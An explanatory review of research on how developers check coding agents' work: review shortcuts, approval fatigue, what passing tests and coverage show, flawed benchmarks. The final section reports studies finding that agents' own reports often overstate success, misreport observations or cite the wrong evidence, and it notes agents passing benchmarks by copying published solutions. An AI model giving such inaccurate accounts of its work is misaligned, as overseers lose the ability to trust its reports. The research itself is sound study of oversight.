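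Evidence on whether skill protects people is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Eladawy and colleagues found no sign that programming experience helped people deal with wrong suggestions, and Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that it improved judgments of assertions. In a survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), more experienced developers reported reading AI-written code more carefully, but careful reading does not guarantee that they find the faults.

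### Experiments that found no loss of scrutiny

Developers do not seem to review code less carefully when they are told an AI system wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled passages in half of the files as AI-generated. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

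Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex one of 25 lines. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure how closely people read, did not change. On these measures, the label did not reduce scrutiny and may have increased it.

The researchers put faults into the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so longer viewing is only indirect evidence of a better review. They also left out tests on purpose, so the result concerns trust in AI authorship, not trust in passing tests. A developer can be wary of AI-written code and still rely on its tests. One engineer said they would glance at such code for something "absolutely stupid" and otherwise "depend on the test cases". In an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues,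 which Khojah and colleagues cite, reviewers who believed a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests.

In the third experiment, the researchers told every participant that the code had passed. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed responses from 79 master's students and 14 professionals who compared pairs of AI-written patches for four real security flaws. After participants chose one patch from each pair, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one and an AI model the other, and let them change their minds.

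Participants abandoned the option they had chosen in 17.2% of cases when they heard that it came from an AI model, and in 6.5% when they heard that it came from a person. The students accounted for this difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label. They showed no sign of favouring or distrusting the AI label, although 14 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

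When explaining their original choices, the professionals mentioned security less often than the students did (in 27% of explanations, compared with 49%) and good coding practice more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken the patches' correctness for granted because they knew that both had passed the tests. The researchers had also checked by hand that every patch worked, so this assumption would have done no harm, but the experiment can't show whether the professionals would have caught a faulty patch that passed the tests.

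## How do developers check agents' work in practice?

Many developers openly admit that they do not read everything a coding agent writes. It is harder to find out what they miss, because nobody plants faults in real work and counts how many get through. Researchers have to rely on interviews, surveys, usage records and the histories of public software projects.

### Shortcuts for reviewing code

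Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents in their jobs at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and did most of their checking after it finished.

The developers found this checking hard because they didn't know the agent's code the way they knew their own, and because they felt obliged to review everything again whenever they asked for a correction, since the agent might have changed something elsewhere. They used four heuristics to cope.

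- **Judging the work by the plan.** Participants often agreed a plan with the agent and then assumed that it had followed the plan. One of them said, "I don't care what it does in between".
- **Treating passing tests as a guarantee.** One participant found test results easier to review than code. Another thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured the whole specification, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
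- **Skimming.** Participants glanced over function names, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram that the agent had drawn of its own code.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when the answers agreed.

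Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They argue that agents produce more than a person can follow, so people have to settle for good-enough supervision. At first, one of the researchers saw the habits as risky shortcuts and another saw them as ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by looking at participants' motives.

All four shortcuts could have missed the online shop's coupon error. A plan to make delivery free above €50 would have looked right, the tests passed, and a skim would have shown a sensible comparison with 50. A second agent could easily have made the same mistake, because the request did not mention coupons. Developers with too much code to read have a good reason to choose which changes to examine, but that doesn't make the shortcuts more reliable. The researchers leave open which of the heuristics are worth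 adopting.

How closely participants checked also depended on the kind of work. One let agents "run wild" on demo prototypes, while another, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers, mainly because confidentiality rules made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Most had generous budgets for AI use, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review. The interviews are good evidence of these habits and the reasons for them, but the group was too small and too similar to show how common the habits are.

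### What developers report in surveys

For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, who regularly use AI coding tools. A quarter said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately. About one in ten people with up to seven years of experience reported reading thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

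The more carefully survey respondents read code, the less often they tended to report accepting it because it "looks right". The correlation was −0.68, where 0 would mean no such pattern and −1 would mean the pattern held without exception. Careful readers also reported fewer cases of accepting code that later turned out to have a subtle bug (−0.53), although all but one of the 116 respondents had done so at least once.

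These figures do not show that careful reading prevents bugs, because each respondent gave both answers at the same time. Someone who is conscientious, or wants to seem so, will tend to report more reading and fewer hasty decisions, whatever effect the reading has. The questions also overlap, since reading every line is nearly the opposite of accepting code because it looks right. Respondents could report only the bugs they knew about, so a developer who skims everything and never learns of silent defects would report fewer bugs than one who keeps finding their own mistakes.

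To establish cause, researchers would need to run an experiment that varies how carefully people read, and count the bugs independently. Latif and colleagues accept this and call the correlations exploratory.

They also watched 14 developers build a small application. One developer doubted the agent's output but kept it, planning to fix any bugs later, because throwing it away would waste tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. This isn't automation bias, because the developer did not believe the output was right, and a more accurate idea of the agent's reliability would not have changed the decision.

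Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in 25 countries in August and September 2026. Their results, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, suggest somewhat more diligent checking. About half of the users (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. They most often compared it with the requirements (63%) or inspected the changed lines (56%), and only 38% said they relied on automated tests or continuous integration. In the Bangladeshi survey, 73.3% ran the code and looked at the output, and 26.7% used unit tests, which check small pieces of a program.

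Relying on tests is therefore common but does not seem to be the main way developers check agents' code. The interviews could give a different impression because most participants worked at a large technology company, where good test suites may be more common. But developers who say they inspect the changed lines may still do so less closely once the tests have passed, and neither survey asked about that.

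Among Wu's respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Approving what agents do

Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily check an agent's requests to run commands or open files as carefully. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven types of action without looking closely, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

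The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who is often casual about just one of the seven types, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. For any single type, between 21% and 36% of respondents often approved requests without close review. The figure was lowest for reading secrets and highest for using the internet or other connected services, so people did take some account of the risk. However, respondents who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to be casual about at least one type (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't explained just by heavy users encountering more incidents and more requests.

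Usage records don't depend on people describing their own habits accurately. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them.

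A 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are fatigued. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97%. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the rejected 3% were the dangerous requests.

Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding exercise and swapping one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repetition wears down attention. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk.

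Many users also limit the requests they see. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still see.

Anthropic published these figures to support a commercial decision. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans have by default replaced most requests to the user with an automated check. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user at all.

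Developers can approve fewer of an agent's actions without supervising it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that as people gained experience, they let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be switching from approving every step to intervening when something looks wrong. Some of the change could also come from people adjusting the product to their taste, since it originally required manual approval by default.

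This kind of supervision is better suited to problems that are visible while the agent works. Wu's respondents mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%), all of which a person watching can see. The shop's agent did nothing that looked unusual, so its developer would have had no reason to interrupt.

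### Do reviewers become more lenient?

Public GitHub projects record who reviewed each pull request, when, and with what result. Researchers can use this data to follow the same reviewers over months without relying on their memory or self-assessment.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise over the period, so reviewers had apparently not become more lenient in general.

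The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after a run of good experiences. They argue that reviewers who had only learned that agents deserve more trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. The fall in comments is weak evidence of habituation, because a better pull request also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that half of the comments in the same data are no more than 11 words long, so they reveal little about how closely reviewers paid attention.

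Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and they acknowledge that approving more of the agents' work would be reasonable if the agents had improved. Approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that steady improvement in the agents was not the whole explanation. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

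Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from the same collection of pull requests. The study compared the work of 669 developers in 103 repositories (where a project's code and its history are stored) before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. However, reviews by 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity changed in the same way, so the shift is not clear evidence that agents made reviewers complacent.

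The method behind this comparison is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that adopted something and subtracts the change in a group that did not. With invented approval rates, it works like this:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in repositories with agents | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Developers in repositories without agents | 55% | 67% | +12 points |

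Subtracting the change in the second row from the 12-point rise in the first leaves no increase to attribute to the agents. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the agents, although they can start at different levels.

Awan attributes the looser reviews to wider changes in software development, not to the adoption of agents. All three of the study's measures of testing improved slightly more among developers who worked with agents, and their pull request descriptions grew by 76.8%. Agents may account for some of these gains, since they can also write tests and descriptions.

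The result is good evidence that agents don't explain the whole decline in review, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Developers whose repositories show no agent activity may still use AI tools on their own computers. If those tools made developers in both groups review less carefully, the subtraction would remove that shared effect.

Awan and Yu also asked different questions. Awan asked whether developers around agents changed more than other developers, while Yu asked whether people treat agents' work differently as they see more of it. Reviewers could grow more lenient towards agents without a noticeable change in their reviewing as a whole. The findings are still hard to reconcile, because Awan found that reviews became more permissive even without agents, while Yu found that approval of human-written work stayed flat or fell.

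A third analysis, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), found that human review of agents' merged pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of them had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. These figures only measure whether anyone reviewed a change, so the reviews themselves may have become more superficial.

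Even that simple measure depends on what counts as a review. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets independent review more often than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such records can show what is changing but not why.

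It is also hard to tell from the records how much passing tests influence reviewers. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that a project's core developers more consistently required passing checks before accepting an agent's work, while occasional contributors were more likely to merge it without running the checks at all. The core developers might also read the code more closely, or they might rely on the checks instead of reading it. In both cases, the project's history would show a passing check followed by an approval.

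## How much does a passing test suite show?

Some reviewers rely on passing tests instead of reading the code, and how well that protects them from missing errors depends on what the tests check. A pass shows that the program gave the expected outputs for the inputs in the tests, on the machine that ran them. Reviewers can only infer whether it would also be right for other inputs.

### A wrong function that passes its tests

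The online shop charges €4.90 for delivery unless the basket comes to more than €50 after any coupon. Suppose the agent wrote this function in Python to work out the charge:

```python
def delivery_charge(basket, coupon):
    if basket > 50:
        return 0
    return 4.90
```

The function receives the value of the coupon but ignores it. The second line should compare `basket - coupon` with 50. The shop's original tests included no coupons, but adding a test with one would not necessarily have exposed the bug. The first three orders below are tests, and no test covers the fourth.

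| Order | Correct charge | Agent's charge |
|---|---|---|
| €40 basket, no coupon | €4.90 | €4.90 |
| €60 basket, no coupon | €0 | €0 |
| €80 basket, €10 coupon | €0 | €0 |
| €55 basket, €10 coupon (not tested) | €4.90 | €0 |

The two versions of the rule give different results only when the coupon takes the basket from above €50 to €50 or less. With a €10 coupon, that means baskets from €50.01 to €60. If a tester always used a €10 coupon and picked basket totals at random between one cent and €100, each test would have a one in ten chance of exposing the fault. The chance that three tests would all miss it is 0.9³, or about 73%. It would take 22 random tests to bring that chance below 10%, but a tester who thought to check what a coupon does near the threshold would need only one.

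### Where the expected results come from

Running more tests does not help if the expected results are wrong. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of expected results, called test oracles, including checks already in the project, new tests based on the requirements, another program that does the same job, and a person's judgement, but any of these can be wrong.

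Another program can supply expected results for any number of inputs, but some of its behaviour reflects choices that nobody required. In one study that Wu, Feng and colleagues review, researchers used the original developers' fixes to generate tests for 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Sixteen of the patches failed these tests. Ten of those were wrong, but the other six failures were false alarms, partly because the program was never meant to handle some of the generated inputs.

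People disagree too. In another study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers looking at each. All five agreed on only 118 (62%). These developers did not maintain the projects, so they may not have known about unwritten requirements.

The least demanding oracle checks only that a program does not crash or misuse memory. It needs no expected answer, and in one dataset it rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches that had passed their tests. It would not catch the coupon error, because a delivery charge of €0 does not cause a crash.

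### Code coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. Developers often use it to judge a test suite because it is easy to measure. The shop's three tests execute every line of the agent's function, so coverage is 100% even though the function is wrong.

Coverage measures which lines the tests execute, not whether the tests check the results. If the three tests called the function without comparing its result to the expected charge, coverage would still be 100%, and the tests would pass whatever charge the function returned. Coverage also does not reveal missing code. The agent never wrote the subtraction, so no unexecuted line shows that it is missing.

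*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) compared the coverage of test suites with their ability to catch artificial faults. Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was usually only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target for its tests.

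Another paper from the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), is more favourable to coverage. It points out that developers rarely choose between several suites for one program, and usually want to know whether the suite they have is any good. Across many open-source projects, the simplest measure, the share of statements executed, predicted the detection of artificial faults better than more elaborate measures did. The two results are compatible. Low coverage is a clear warning, because a suite that executes a fifth of the code can't catch faults in the rest. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite is good, because the tests may not check the code they execute.

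### Mutation testing

The obvious way to rate a test suite is to count how many of a program's real faults it catches. But as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, point out, nobody usually knows what all the faults are. Mutation testing gets around this by adding faults on purpose:

1. Start with a version of the program that passes its tests.
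2. Make a copy with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. This copy is a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one fails, the suite has caught it.
4. Repeat this for many mutants and work out the share that the suite caught.

This share, the mutation score, estimates how strong the tests are. The correct delivery function checks whether `basket - coupon > 50`. Here are five mutants of it, with the results of the shop's three tests on each.

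| Change | Tests that fail | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | All three | Yes |
| `>` becomes `>=` | None | No |
| `-` becomes `+` | None | No |
| Free delivery costs €1 | €60 basket, €80 basket | Yes |
| Standard delivery costs €5.90 | €40 basket | Yes |

The score is 3 out of 5, or 60%, although coverage is 100%. The two mutants the suite missed show which tests are missing. One charges the wrong amount only when the total is exactly €50, and the other adds the coupon instead of subtracting it. A test with a €55 basket and a €10 coupon would catch the second and raise the score to 80%. A test with a basket of exactly €50 would then raise it to 100%.

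Some mutants behave the same as the original, so no test can catch them. For instance, if every price is in whole cents, "more than €50" and "at least €50.01" mean the same thing. Such mutants lower the score unfairly until someone identifies and removes them. The score also depends on which changes the tool makes, and small changes to operators may not resemble the mistakes that people or agents make.

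A more serious limitation is that mutation testing treats the current code as correct. Suppose the shop had run it on the agent's wrong function. That function has no minus sign to change, so only four of the five mutants remain. Together, the three original tests and a test with a €50 basket would catch all four. The score would be 100%, even though the function would still give free delivery to customers who did not qualify for it.

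### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem long before coding agents existed. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the published results of three early repair tools, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015).

Most of the reported patches gave wrong outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed, so they were not even plausible. Errors in the evaluation software had hidden this. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, some of the test setups checked poor substitutes for the program's output. When the tools repaired PHP, software that runs other programs, the repaired version was used to help judge its own tests.

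The overwhelming majority of the patches were also incorrect, and most of the accepted ones amounted to deleting part of the program. If a feature crashes, removing it stops the crash, and the tests pass unless one of them checks that the feature still works. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches, and at least as many patches that passed the tests, as each of the three earlier tools.

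The November 2026 framework by Wu, Feng and colleagues applies the lessons of this research to coding agents. They reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks, and recommend recording five things whenever someone calls a patch correct. For the shop's change, assuming that staff wrote the 212 tests beforehand, the record might look like this:

| What to record | The shop's change |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the tests, and whether the agent could use them while working | Staff wrote them, and the agent ran them |
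| Which behaviour they cover | Orders without coupons |
| Where the expected results came from | The shop's delivery policy |
| What actually ran | All 212 tests, with none skipped |
| Who judged the change correct, and on what grounds | The developer, because the tests passed |

The gap in the second row is easy to see in the record but not in "212 tests passed". The framework gives no overall score, because strong evidence in one row can't make up for a weakness in another. The paper proposing the framework does not test whether such records help reviewers or how much extra work they take.

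The first row matters because an agent that can run the tests can keep revising its code until they pass. The tests then help select the code, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code is correct than passing tests the agent never saw.

Even a project's full set of tests can miss faults. In one audit that Wu, Feng and colleagues cite, researchers took 877 AI-written patches that had passed the tests selected for their tasks. They then ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written, which showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Next, they compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix on newly generated inputs and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct, which usually means that nobody had specified what the program should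 do in that case.

### Code that works but is insecure

Security faults are particularly likely to survive ordinary tests, which mostly check that a program does what its users want, not what else an attacker could make it do. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 security tasks to seven agent systems. In one task, a program put text from outside into a command and ran it, so an attacker could run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command. The tests passed because they used only harmless text.

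Of 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the functional checks but were flagged by automatic security checks. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed that 170 of these were insecure. In 82 of the 170, the agent had left out a protection the task needed, and in 36 it had added one that was too weak. In the other 52, the repair had introduced a vulnerability.

The 170 cases are about 17% of the results, but that percentage is a poor guide to what current agents do. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose later tasks to find more of the patterns they had already seen. Some of their classifications are also open to dispute. A second researcher independently classified 35 flagged cases as real, partial or false alarms, and agreed with the first on 28. The 17% could also be too low, because nobody read the patches that the automatic checks did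 not flag.

### What audits of coding benchmarks found

AI companies measure coding agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. For years the best known was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a real issue and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the issue is gone and whether everything that worked before still works. Expert engineers checked the tasks, so these tests were better than many that developers rely on.

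In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had reviewed each task. It found serious flaws in the tests or the task descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many tests accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked more than the task description asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two other faults.

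The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of certain tasks or their published fixes. On one task, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had added it.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, which are more likely to be flawed. Still, it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed even if the 362 tasks outside that group are perfect. Epoch AI, a research group, had put the share at between 5% and 10%. An agent that failed all 82 tasks could score at most 83.6%. The best of 18 models in Goel, Steenhoek and Hu's *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) scored 89.4%, so it presumably passed some tasks that OpenAI had considered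 nearly impossible. It may have memorized the published fixes or guessed the right names.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are also broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in an audit led by AI agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that agents also sometimes pass tests without solving the task, for instance by copying the published solution from a project's history.

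Making tests stricter allows less incorrect code to pass but can cause more correct code to fail. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The project's researchers first had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the original developers' fix.

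### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Test results can also be compared with the judgement of people who know the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of those. To adjust for how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%.

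After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' judgement than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They knew these patches had passed, so a pass alone was not always enough for them to accept a patch. But all of the maintainers had been told about the passes, and they also knew they were in a study, so the comparison can't show whether knowing about a pass influenced them.

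Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but maintainers turned others down for their style. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that shows how a patch can pass a test and still contain a silent defect. Agents had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if anyone later changed where the new function sends warnings, the first line of each long warning would go to a different place from the rest.

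Unlike most human contributors, METR's agents had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models. METR also found little sign of tests rejecting valid patches. Maintainers who reviewed patches that had failed the tests found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's audit, which deliberately looked for problems among the hardest tasks.

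In FrontierCode, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues introduced, maintainers decide which requirements a change must meet before they would merge it, and a solution that misses any of these scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) put more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that the agent could work out from the code. For example, a user might report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in similar code nearby. A test based on the report would pass once the agent fixed the reported bug, even if the other remained.

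Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, released this version in October 2026. The highest score it listed at release was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 54.6% on the previous version. These scores combine several qualities, so they don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Human work did not always meet the standard either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. In its reviews, Cognition often found special cases that those changes overlooked, and one change contained a security vulnerability.

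### When the agent writes the tests

Suppose the shop's agent notices that no test covers coupons and adds one that repeats its misunderstanding. The test expects a delivery charge of €0 for a €55 basket with a €10 coupon. This is worse than having no coupon test, because a reviewer who searches the tests for "coupon" will find one that passes. If a colleague later corrects the function, the test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

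Enoiu lists twelve ways to over-rely on testing agents. One is "oracle overreliance", which means accepting an agent's expected results when little supports them.

Wu, Feng and colleagues measured how often AI-written tests accept bad repairs. AI tools wrote both the repairs and the tests for 449 tasks. The researchers then ran tests that the tools had not seen, once on the first version of each repair and again after the tools had revised the code using their own tests.

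| Model and stage | Repairs that passed the AI-written tests | Of these, failed the unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the number of repairs that passed both sets of tests from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But each model also gained 22 repairs that passed its own tests, and most of that increase (14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o) came from repairs that failed the unseen tests. Both models are old, and the counts don't show how many failures came from a shared misunderstanding rather than from incomplete tests. Some of the unseen tests may also have been too strict.

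Goel and colleagues report more favourable results for newer agents. They put 1,962 artificial bugs into code that GitHub's Copilot agent had written with various models. The agent's own tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's official tests. The agent's tests also caught 102 bugs that the official tests missed.

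This result is consistent with the earlier one. Goel and colleagues used only code that had already passed the official tests, which excluded most cases where the agent had misunderstood the task. Mutation testing also uses the existing code as its standard, so it measures how well the agent's tests would detect a later change to that code. The tests can do this well even when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code.

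One common safeguard is to run the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail. FrontierCode requires this for some tasks. The check catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it does not catch tests with a wrong expected result. For example, the shop's original code charged €4.90 for delivery on every order. The agent's mistaken coupon test expects €0, so it would fail on the original code and pass on the new code, as a correct test should.

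In a benchmark that Wu, Feng and colleagues describe, AI-written tests in the best configuration failed on the original code and passed on the official fix in 59.3% of tasks. For only 9.2% of tasks, the tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one in a collection of more than a hundred alternatives. This second requirement is strict, but it is closer than the first to what people expect of a test suite when they approve code because it passed.

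### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a small update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike explained the failure in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* and, the following month, in a longer root cause analysis.

The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. The rules could use 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied them with only 20. This did no harm for months, because every earlier rule of this type, and every rule CrowdStrike used in its tests, accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. When computers tried to read that value, they read memory they should not have, and Windows crashed.

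Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked and passed the new rules. It was built on the same false assumption as the faulty rule, that all 21 pieces of information would be available. CrowdStrike did not first try the new rules on a group of its own or its customers' computers. Such a trial would have revealed the problem at once.

The company said it was confident in the update because it had tested this type of rule in March, it trusted the validator's checks, and earlier rules of the same type had worked. None of those earlier successes had involved reading the 21st value.

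## How accurate are agents' reports of their own work?

An agent's report can be wrong even when the edits and passing tests it describes are real. Two studies from 2026 found false or unsupported claims in a large share of reports. One examined real development sessions, and the other gave agents long reviewing tasks and recorded which files they opened.

### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared the claims in each report with the records of the session up to that point, including the commands the agent had run and their output. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they could support, but not merely because a test was lacking.

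Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not count claims they could neither confirm nor refute from the records. The share may also differ at companies, since SWE-chat covers only public projects whose developers agreed to have their sessions logged.

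The researchers used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user they would now see every result, but the page still asked for 100 |
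| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for missing sound without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, based on a health check of the previous version |

Some claims belong to more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 339.

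Agents overstated success in three main ways. In 110 claims, the agent called work complete when a required part was missing or still wrong. In 71, it promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition, as with the search limit. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as an edit or a limited test, as proof that a feature worked.

These claims are easier to get wrong than a claim like "I edited this file", because "everything is done" is false if any part of the task is missing. Their share is probably also higher because the researchers' cases were false claims that users caught. A user who tries a feature and sees it fail has reason to complain, but may not notice a wrong explanation as long as the repair works. The mix among all false claims could therefore differ from the 69.3% found here.

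In one case, a user wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the project's main repository, while the pull request took its code from the contributor's own copy of the project. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried again in the wrong place before it found the right one. The tests were good evidence about the merged code, but no test of the code could have shown that it was in the wrong repository.

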